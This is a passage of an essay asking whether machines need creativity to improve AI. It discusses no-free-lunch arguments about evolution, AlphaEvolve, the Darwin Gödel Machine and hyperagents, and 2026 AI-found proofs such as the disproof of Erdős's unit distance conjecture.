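Biologists often picture possible genomes as places on a map, where the height of each place is the fitness of an organism with that genome. Natural selection tends to climb this landscape. Häggström (2005) explains in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* that Dembski starts from the fact that picking DNA sequences at random would practically never produce a large animal. Häggström agrees, and puts the odds against it at a 1 followed by at least a thousand zeros. But Dembski then uses the no-free-lunch (NFL) theorem to argue that natural selection can't be expected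 to do any better than random picking, unless a designer has adapted either the landscape or the method to suit the other.

But the theorem averages over landscapes that never occur. Häggström points out that treating all landscapes as equally likely is the same as choosing the fitness of every genome separately at random, so that the fitnesses of neighboring genomes are unrelated. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a more exact version of the theorem. It says that for a set of equally likely problems, all methods tie exactly when shuffling the scores of any problem in the set always yields a problem in the set. They say that the kinds of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

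Genomes do not have random landscapes either. According to *Conservation of arguments* (2025), a post on the evolution blog Panda's Thumb, a single mutation in a human genome on a random landscape would do as much damage as about 2.25 billion mutations at once. In reality, every child has dozens of new mutations, and most children are healthy. The post also gives a physical reason to expect smoother landscapes. Forces weaken with distance and processes in different parts of the body are mostly separate, so a change in the genes for earwax generally has little effect on the kidneys.

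Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the theorem was never a claim that all problems are equally likely. But he warns against dismissing it just because the world isn't random, since a method must also suit the problems it is used on. Critics of Dembski therefore need evidence that real fitness landscapes suit hill climbing, and the mild effects of most mutations are evidence of this.

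A model in *Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) shows how much difference a good landscape makes. An organism has 1,000 DNA bases, each of which can be one of four kinds. At each step, it moves to the fittest of the 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one base, if that sequence is fitter than its own. Even one such step makes it about 3,000 times more likely to reach the best sequence than choosing a sequence at random would.

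In English's simulations on a completely random landscape, the climber typically got stuck at a point higher than 99.98 percent of all sequences. But there are so many sequences that the number of better ones would still have 599 digits. The climber would do much better on a smooth landscape. If each base affected fitness independently of the others, the climber would reach the best sequence in at most 1,000 steps from any starting point.

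### Where the information comes from

Dembski responds by asking why the landscape should be smooth. In a passage quoted in *Conservation of arguments*, he says that the mountain evolution has to climb might have been sheer on all sides, and that one with a gentle path to the top may itself be improbable. *The Search for a Search*, which he wrote with Marks, extends the mathematics to the problem of finding a good search method, which they think is even harder. Peter Jeavons argues more moderately that experience in computer science supports the claim that evolutionary mechanisms need a lot of fine-tuning.

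Felsenstein and English reply that the ordinary laws of physics make fitness landscapes smooth, and that anyone who thinks a designer chose those laws should argue with cosmologists instead of biologists. Whoever is right, the dispute does little to help Marks's argument against a singularity, because the laws of physics are already in place and machines can take advantage of them as well as animals can. His argument depends on the claim that a human programmer must supply something new in every round of improvement, and the theorem doesn't support that claim.

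Dembski and Marks mention listening to the lock's tumblers as another source of information. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, someone who listens can solve each wheel separately and open the lock in at most 50 tries. Somebody had to think of listening, but only once, because the same trick opens every lock of that type, and the clicks come from the lock. Likewise, a programmer may decide that a program should keep the AI designs that do best on a test, but the test results come from running the designs.

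Problems in AI may have this helpful kind of structure. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that most real data are simple, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost no random strings can be compressed much, but real data sets compress well, and neural networks favor simple patterns. Networks designed to recognize images even learned from tables of data on airline delays. This is evidence about learning from data, and finding a better design for an AI system may be harder. But it counts against the idea that every new problem needs a person to supply information tailored to it.

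Wolpert would call a preference for simplicity an assumption that the theorem can't justify. That seems right, but human inventors depend on such assumptions too. The theorem covers any rule for choosing what to test next based on earlier results, so if it ruled out invention by machines, it would be hard to see how people could invent anything either.

### Billions of years and a great deal of luck

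The argument from evolution has a more serious limitation. It shows that a process without insight can produce intelligence, but a singularity also has to be fast, and evolution took billions of years to produce people.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how much computation it would take to repeat the relevant part of evolution. They count only creatures with nervous systems, which have existed for less than a billion years. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to allow for other animals. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, within one year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. If machines kept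 improving at the rate ordinary computers had been, they would reach only about the bottom of that range after another century.

An engineer could save a lot of this effort. Natural selection didn't select only for intelligence, which uses energy and delays maturity. Much of the effort went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the effort by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and that even a rough estimate is hard to make. The range matters for the debate about creativity because much of the saving would have to come from cleverly designed searches. Insight may therefore be necessary to produce intelligence within a human lifetime, even if it isn't necessary to produce it eventually.

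Shulman and Bostrom also question how much our own existence proves. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. So we can't infer that intelligence is easy to evolve just because we evolved. This also weakens an argument in *Conservation of arguments* that fitness landscapes must be smooth because we are here, though it doesn't weaken the evidence from mutations. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the details of the evolutionary record rule out many, but not all, hypotheses on which intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

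Self-improving AI would have one large advantage over this kind of simulation, because it would start with systems that can already write programs and reason about them rather than with worms. The computation needed to repeat evolution is therefore a poor estimate of the computation needed for the next improvement to AI. It is mostly a reason not to treat evolution's success as a forecast for AI.

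### Deutsch on explanations

A bird's genes contain the information needed to build a wing, but no explanation of why wings work. The physicist David Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, and says researchers should look for this property in artificial general intelligence (AGI). On this view, natural selection created a great deal of useful knowledge without thinking, whereas a general intelligence must be creative, because the ability to create new explanations is what makes it a general intelligence.

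Deutsch disagrees with Marks about machines. His essay *Creative blocks* states in its subtitle that the laws of physics imply that artificial intelligence must be possible. But he doubts that the usual way of writing programs will lead to it, because he thinks the ability that sets human brains apart can't be specified in advance as other features of programs can. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, his points in a talk in Cambridge included that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" and that AGI is inevitable but very hard.

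Deutsch also denies that anyone can test for AGI as one tests a piece of software, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He was responding to a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed for a future model, GPT-8. Deutsch says we know that people are general intelligences by "telling their story", meaning a history of choosing what to care about, noticing a problem, guessing at explanations and criticizing them. He contrasted human thinking with mechanically turning "prompts into output".

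He understandably wants more than correct answers, but a story of discovery is weak evidence by itself. Language models are trained on many accounts of how scientists made discoveries and can write another on request. To check the story, one would have to compare it with records of what the system actually tried, and find out whether anyone had told it which problem to work on.

If Deutsch is right about what general intelligence is, the necessity premise is partly true, because machines that equalled people in every intellectual task would have to be able to create explanations. But whatever made them wouldn't necessarily need the same ability. Natural selection couldn't explain anything, yet it produced people who can, without anyone specifying the ability in advance. Training a neural network might conceivably do the same, since nobody writes the network's settings, but the example of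 evolution doesn't show whether current training methods will.

Explanations can, however, speed up invention because they carry over to new problems. An engineer who understands lift can design a propeller as well as a wing, while a process that only keeps what works may have to start again with each new problem. If AI systems could never explain why a training method works, they might improve it steadily but still be slow to find a different one.

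### Searching without a goal

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman have a different reason to think that steady improvement isn't enough. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) describes Stanley's argument that ambitious goals are deceptive, because the steps that lead to them often don't resemble them. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. Stanley also argues that someone who wants to become a billionaire shouldn't take an ordinary job and try to maximize the salary. He advises dropping the objective and searching for novelty instead.

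A maze shows how this can work as a method for computers. Suppose a program is evolving controllers for a robot that has to reach an exit, and there is a wall just in front of the exit. The numbers here are invented:

| Where the robot stops | Distance to the exit | Distances to the three nearest earlier stopping points | Novelty (their average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the wall | 2 m | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m | 0.2 m |
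| In a side corridor | 14 m | 4, 5 and 6 m | 5 m |

A program that rewards getting close to the exit keeps the first robot and goes on breeding robots that bump into the wall, while one that rewards novelty keeps the second. The corridor where the second robot stopped leads away from the exit, but it may be the only way around the wall. Once many robots have stopped in the corridor, stopping there is no longer new, and the program starts to favor robots that end up somewhere else.

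Natural selection fits this picture fairly well. Felsenstein and English object to treating evolution as a search for a fixed target, because a species can flourish without finding the best possible genome. The early animals whose descendants became human were good enough at their own way of life, not failed attempts at being human, and some of what they evolved turned out to be useful for something else.

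Something can be new without being any good, as with the word lists in the creativity tests, where random nouns scored higher than any model's. A maze has only so many places to stop, so a robot that keeps trying new ones will probably find the exit. There are vastly more ways to build an AI system, and most of the new ones don't work at all. Somebody also has to decide what counts as different. In the maze it is where the robot stops, but it is much less obvious what makes one training method interestingly different from another. Stanley sees exploration as more than a formula. As Budd and Scarfe describe his view, an intelligent being has to be able to keep pursuing interesting things for their own sake.

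Still, a program can follow the rule in the table without being curious, so the frequent success of unplanned exploration doesn't show that the explorer needs insight. It does suggest that a self-improving system that maximized only one score could get stuck, as the robots did at the wall.

Making better AI strictly requires creativity only in a thin sense. The process has to produce designs that are new and work better, which is the standard definition of creativity applied to products. For that it needs a source of variation and an evaluator, an automatic check on whether an attempt succeeded. In natural selection, mutations supply the variation and survival is the check. Natural selection produced intelligence without intentions or explanations, so neither is necessary for producing it. They may be necessary for producing it quickly, and then the question is how much of the work of improving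 AI a machine can do by trying things and keeping what scores well.

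## AlphaEvolve: a program that improves programs, including its own training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by repeatedly changing them and keeping the changes that score well. Like natural selection, it needs variation and a test of fitness, but its variations are far from random because they come from a language model that has learned from a great deal of human code. Google has used it on software that trains Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

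According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch, first showed in 2023 that language models could write functions that help solve an open scientific problem. FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of suggestions from small language models. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of suggestions. It works better with better language models, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones.

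### How it works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what a user has to supply. One thing is a program that already runs, however badly, with marks around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The other is an evaluator, which runs any new version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. Selection: it picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions, plus a few others as inspiration.
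2. Prompt: it shows these programs and their scores to a language model, along with any background that the user has provided.
3. Proposal: the language model suggests specific edits to the parent. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, makes many suggestions, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, makes occasional better ones.
4. Evaluation: AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the result, usually starting with easy tests so that bad programs drop out early.
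5. Storage: the new program goes into the database with its scores.

In an illustration by Novikov and colleagues, the program being improved trains a network to recognize images. The language model's output describes the network as having only three blocks of layers, and suggests adding three more and switching to a different training algorithm. A random mutation would rarely produce such a sensible edit.

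The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one. A search that only improved the current best program could get stuck, like the robots that kept bumping into the wall near the exit of the maze.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries in the answer. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. He multiplied sums and differences of entries in such a way that the unwanted parts cancel. The top right entry of the answer, for example, is

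a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

This entry takes two multiplications either way, but Strassen's method saves one overall by reusing each product on the left in another entry. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using the method on the blocks, and again inside them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the ordinary 64.

AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers, which include the real numbers. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 either could not be used on blocks or worked only in a special arithmetic with two numbers. The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns require using the method six times over, which takes (48/49)⁶ as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 12 percent fewer. This comparison ignores additions, which also take time.

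AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for the 48 products, and that program found them. Each product has 16 coefficients for the entries of A, 16 for those of B and 16 for its part in the answer, so the program has to find 2,304 numbers that satisfy 4,096 equations. The starting version used a standard technique, adjusting random numbers little by little to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each new version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached it. Over 15 mutations, the language model changed the training algorithm, added random noise and introduced a penalty that pushed the coefficients toward whole and half numbers, among other things.

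Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve was the first to reduce the number of multiplications for 4×4 complex matrices to 48, after 56 years. That is doubtful, because Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in a paper dated November 2024, as Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) point out in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They also cite later work which maintains that the two methods are different, because no change of coordinates turns one into the other. AlphaEvolve therefore seems to have found a new method, but perhaps not the first with 48 multiplications. Dumas and colleagues also rewrote AlphaEvolve's method to use only fractions and whole numbers, which they consider a first step toward showing that it is useful in practice.

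AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 other mathematical problems, each of which involved finding an object with some property. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. Some of the gains were tiny. For example, in 11 dimensions it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

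### A small improvement to its own training

AlphaEvolve's contribution to training Gemini came from a different task than the new multiplication method, though the two are sometimes confused. Chips multiply large matrices in pieces, called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve looked for a rule for choosing the tile size in one important kernel, a small program that runs on Google's AI chips. The evaluator measured how long the kernel took on real chips. AlphaEvolve's changes could not make the answers wrong, because the rule affects only how the chip divides the work.

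With the new rule, the kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the rule that experts had designed, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. Google's engineers had collected realistic matrix shapes and kept half of them back to test the rule on shapes that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search. The search took days, while engineers had previously spent months on such work. In another project, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity.

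These figures come from Google, and outsiders can't easily check them. But they are plausible, partly because they are so modest. Google also put both rules to use, which it would have little reason to do if they didn't work.

The gain in training time is self-improvement, but in a limited sense. Gemini models helped speed up the training of Gemini models. Training the same model in 1 percent less time doesn't make it more intelligent, although Google can use the time it saves to train a better one.

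### Where the new ideas came from

Marks would presumably credit the creativity to the people who wrote the evaluator. They did supply the goal, but an evaluator can check an answer without containing one. To test a multiplication method, a program only has to confirm that the 4,096 equations hold, which doesn't show how to find a method that uses only 48 products.

But people did more than write evaluators. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to present them to the system. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. This work is creative, and the people who did it deserve some of the credit for the results.

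Novikov and colleagues removed the other parts one at a time to find out what each contributed. They tested every removal on the matrix problem, and two of them also on the touching-spheres problem.

| What they changed | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Always started from the original program | Building on earlier successes |
| Used only a small language model | The quality of the proposals |
| Left out the background information | Knowledge about the problem supplied in the prompt |
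| Allowed changes to only one part of the program | Freedom to redesign the whole search |
| Stopped the language model from adding to its own instructions | Instructions written by the machine |

Every change made the results worse. Repeatedly asking the same language model to improve the same program did worse than the full system, so the search contributed something that the model's proposals lacked. The search also did worse with a weaker model, so the results didn't come only from trying many things. The evidence covers only two problems, with three runs for each version, and Novikov and colleagues plot the results without giving exact numbers. They also didn't test a version with random edits in place of the language model, which would have shown how much the model's knowledge matters.

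*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that uses the same general method as AlphaEvolve and matched or beat its published results on five of nine problems. Much of AlphaEvolve's success therefore seems to come from the method rather than from anything specific to Google's models.

Most of the edits to the matrix program were techniques that researchers had used in this kind of program for years, such as adding noise and penalties. Their combination was new, which makes it an example of what Boden calls combinational creativity. The evaluator selected the good combinations, the part Boden considered hard. The coefficients of the 48 products are better described as exploratory creativity, since they are a new solution to equations that people had written down long before.

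### One percent, fifty times

If AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by another 1 percent in every round, then after fifty rounds training would take 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 of the original time, a cut of about 40 percent. But if the gains started at 1 percent and halved each round, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the total cut could never exceed 2 percent, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2.

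| Rounds | Total cut if every gain is 1% | Total cut if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 4.90% | 1.93% |
| 10 | 9.56% | 1.98% |
| 50 | 39.50% | 1.99% |

The difference depends on whether there is always something else to improve. Google's figures suggest that further work on the same kernel would soon follow the pattern on the right. If making the kernel 23 percent faster saved 1 percent of the training time, the kernel must have originally taken up only about 4 or 5 percent of that time. Eliminating the rest of the kernel's time would save only another 3 or 4 percent. To make fifty equal gains, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other parts of the process with as much room for improvement.

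There is also a limit to how fast a given chip can run a fixed calculation. After that, training gets faster only with better chips or a method that needs less calculation. Creativity might be necessary at this point even if it wasn't before, though AlphaEvolve's edits to the matrix program show that a machine can also improve a method.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that an improvement takes months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. If each round took three months, fifty rounds would take more than twelve years and make training about 1.65 times as fast, which would be useful but nowhere near an intelligence explosion.

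For the process to accelerate, the gains would have to get bigger or the rounds shorter. The test with a small model suggests that improving the language model that makes the proposals would lead to bigger gains. Novikov and colleagues propose training the next generation of models on what AlphaEvolve discovers, but had not yet done so.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system can also make bigger gains by improving the part of itself that makes the improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Proving this about a real AI system is practically impossible, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries changes and tests the results.

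It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reviews records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

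The experiments used two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench consists of problems from real software projects written in the language Python, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the percentages of tasks solved were:

| Tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
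| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

When the best of many agents is chosen by its score on a set of tasks, that score is probably partly luck. In the two Polyglot rows, the best agent's score dropped on the full set of tasks, but most of the gain remained. The improvements also carried over to a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 percent.

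The agents made practical inventions, such as a tool for viewing and changing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and a method of trying a task several times and having a language model choose the best attempt. Human engineers had already come up with much the same things. The best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best independently checked, human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best commercial ones.

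The comparison with simpler versions is more relevant to compounding. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the first agent write all the changes, the gains came early and soon tapered off. The gains lasted longer when agents that had improved themselves wrote the changes. The archive also helped. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

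The language model stayed fixed, though, so the agents became better at using it without improving it. The agents also couldn't alter the programmers' rules for running the archive and choosing parents. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### Improving the improver

The most important successor so far is probably the system in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which addresses another limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine. That machine used a handwritten procedure to turn an agent's failures into instructions for the next change. It also relied on self-editing being a programming task, so an agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not get better at rewriting itself as a result.

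A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that makes the changes, and it can rewrite both. On Polyglot, it improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also improved at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and at designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. For the robot, the agents practiced only on rewards for walking forward, then had to design one that made it raise its body as high as possible. They almost always produced a reward that taught it to jump. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task often produced rewards that only taught it to stand tall, but the difference between the two systems' overall scores was not statistically significant.

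Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the part that makes changes had learned anything general. They took that part from agents that had worked on papers and robots, and had it improve an agent that graded solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, it produced much better graders, while the original version typically made no progress. It had learned, among other things, to keep a memory and track how well earlier versions had done.

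This is better evidence than AlphaEvolve provides that a machine can get better at improving machines, but the starting point was very low. The first grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the early progress was only learning the right one. The language models, tasks and scoring also stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

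### Problems without a score

All these systems need a goal that a computer can score. Novikov and colleagues call this AlphaEvolve's main limitation, since it rules out experiments that people have to do by hand. They say a language model can grade ideas when no exact test exists, but they did not design AlphaEvolve for that.

Much of AI development can be scored, for example by how long a program takes or how many problems a model solves. But some scores take too much computing to obtain. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test one program, and it may test thousands. Nobody could train thousands of leading language models to compare training methods. The evaluator would have to use small models instead, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

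Where no score exists, a system could learn to predict human judgments, as the hyperagents did with research papers. The best agents agreed with the conferences' decisions about 71 percent of the time. But a system that used such predictions as its evaluator would learn to write papers that resemble accepted ones, whether or not they contained discoveries. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that improving a score step by step also can't teach an agent to choose good hypotheses or recognize that an approach has failed.

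## Mathematical proofs of 2026: new ideas or known methods combined?

AlphaEvolve can improve a program step by step because every version gets a score. Proofs are harder to find this way. Experts or software can check a finished proof, but an unfinished one usually has no score to show how close it is, so whoever is looking for the proof has to judge which approaches are worth pursuing. Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could not anticipate any mathematical truth. That no longer holds for the best machines, since AI systems in 2026 settled questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades, though it is harder to say how original their proofs are.

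### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbors and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighboring grid points are one unit apart, a point well inside the grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four of them lie straight along the grid lines, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns all these distances into 1, which gives about 6n pairs. At a distance of √325 there are 24 other points, which gives about 12n pairs, and larger grids allow even better choices. With the best choice, the number of pairs grows like

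n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. Because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent creeps down toward 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. According to Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, most experts probably believed him. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3), which leaves plenty of room for him to be wrong.

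He was wrong. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ greater than 0. The model's proof didn't give a value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that 0.014 works, and published the details in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The conjecture excluded every fixed δ greater than 0, so even this small value disproves it, although n^0.014 doubles only when n grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹.

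OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and that it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the presentation. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, points out that the paper has no human co-authors.

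### How the construction works

A point with coordinates (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The points of a square grid are then the numbers for which a and b are whole, called the Gaussian integers. In the grid that Erdős shrank to a fifth, one of the steps of length 1 is (3 + 4i)/5. It comes from a way of factoring 5 that ordinary whole numbers don't allow, namely 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i):

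(2 + i) / (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) / 5

The numbers 2 + i and 2 − i are mirror images, so they have the same length, and dividing one by the other gives a number of length 1. Every prime that splits into mirror-image factors provides more steps of length 1. Erdős used only the Gaussian integers, with more and more primes. But larger primes require a finer grid with more points, so the gain per point shrinks.

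OpenAI's model instead kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. It used number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions by adding numbers such as i or √5. A field's degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, so the field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2. Alon and colleagues give a simplified version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

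1. Take a series of number fields of higher and higher degree, 2f, in all of which a single prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of mirror-image factors.
2. Combine these factors, using powers up to some number k. Each pair allows k + 1 choices, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations.
3. Allow for the fact that some combinations of factors don't correspond to any number in the field. At least ((k + 1)/r²)^f steps of length 1 remain, where r is a limit on how complicated the fields are for their degree. If k is large enough compared with r, this number grows quickly with f.
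4. Each number in such a field has f different positions in the plane, one for each way of representing the field by complex numbers (apart from mirror images). Collect the numbers, with a fixed denominator, whose positions all lie within a certain distance of the center.
5. Draw just one of the positions of each number. Any two numbers that differ by one of the steps are then exactly one unit apart.

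Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising f by 1 multiplies the number of points by 100 and the number of unit pairs by 110. Then there are N = 100^f points and 110^f unit pairs, or about N^1.02. The exponent stays at 1.02 however large N gets. In the simplified proof the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

All this depends on r staying the same while the degree rises. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that there are endless series of such fields, known as infinite class field towers. Number theorists knew them well, and others had used them to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres in many dimensions.

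### What mathematicians made of it

The companion paper by Alon and colleagues includes comments from all nine authors. They agree that the proof is correct and important but differ on how much of a new idea it contains.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, was surprised by the news. He was a little less surprised when he learned that the model had found a counterexample, and less again when he saw that it generalized Erdős's own construction. He says people had missed the counterexample because a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number fields worth trying, and know enough about class field towers to finish the proof. He also doubts that we can learn much about geometry from the proof, because it introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

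The idea looks more obvious now than it did before. Sawin points out that replacing the Gaussian integers with any other fixed field of a suitable kind gives Erdős's result again, with no sign that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself and thought of letting the degree increase, but he found this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious, and suggests that AI may be able to persist with complicated constructions for longer than people without getting overwhelmed.

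Arul Shankar gives the model the most credit. He says it had an original, ingenious idea and carried it out, though he also calls the proof very "human". He read the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working. Most of it is attempts to find a counterexample, using many areas of mathematics, and when the model reached the crucial idea, it pursued it methodically. One line reads, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Such notes are useful evidence of where an idea came from, though Tim Gowers observes that each step may have a lot of further thought behind it.

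Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if experts like those who wrote the paper had worked together to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. If she is right, the model succeeded more because it looked where people weren't looking than because it had a rare gift. She also warns that the result doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof.

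Gowers proposes a way to make the question more exact. He would measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possible series. Ten bits of hints make 1,024 series to try, while 40 bits make about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, and others would be to generalize the known construction and, as Sawin suggested, to try fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. The first hint is worth more than one bit because it is so surprising. Even so, Gowers thinks the whole series would be fairly short, and that the proof with which Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved a related problem of Erdős's would need a longer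 one. He stresses that he is speculating, and he expects AI soon to produce proofs that are harder to explain away.

The unit distance proof is mainly an example of combinational creativity, because it combines a construction from geometry with a theory from algebra that geometers had not thought to use. Boden considered telling good combinations from bad the hard part, and the model apparently did some of this too, since it had to recognize a promising approach among many without anyone scoring them. Wood's warning limits how much this proves, because if the model often accepts its own bad proofs, the people who check them still do much of the selecting.

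### Navier–Stokes and the outside force

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a much bigger result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move and have uses from weather forecasting to aircraft design. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid with velocity u. The right side gives the effects of pressure p, viscosity ν (the fluid's internal friction), and any outside force f, such as stirring. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach an infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blowup. No real fluid does this, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

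The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with $1 million for a solution. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the official problem statement allows four kinds of answer. Two are proofs that smooth flows always stay smooth. The other two are proofs of a blowup, and these allow an outside force to push the fluid.

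If any force were allowed, the problem would be easy. Someone could write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation and work out the force it needs. That force would normally become infinite too, so the fluid would blow up only because it was pushed infinitely hard. The prize problem therefore requires the force to stay smooth. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward, getting thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite. The other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

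### An unfinished program

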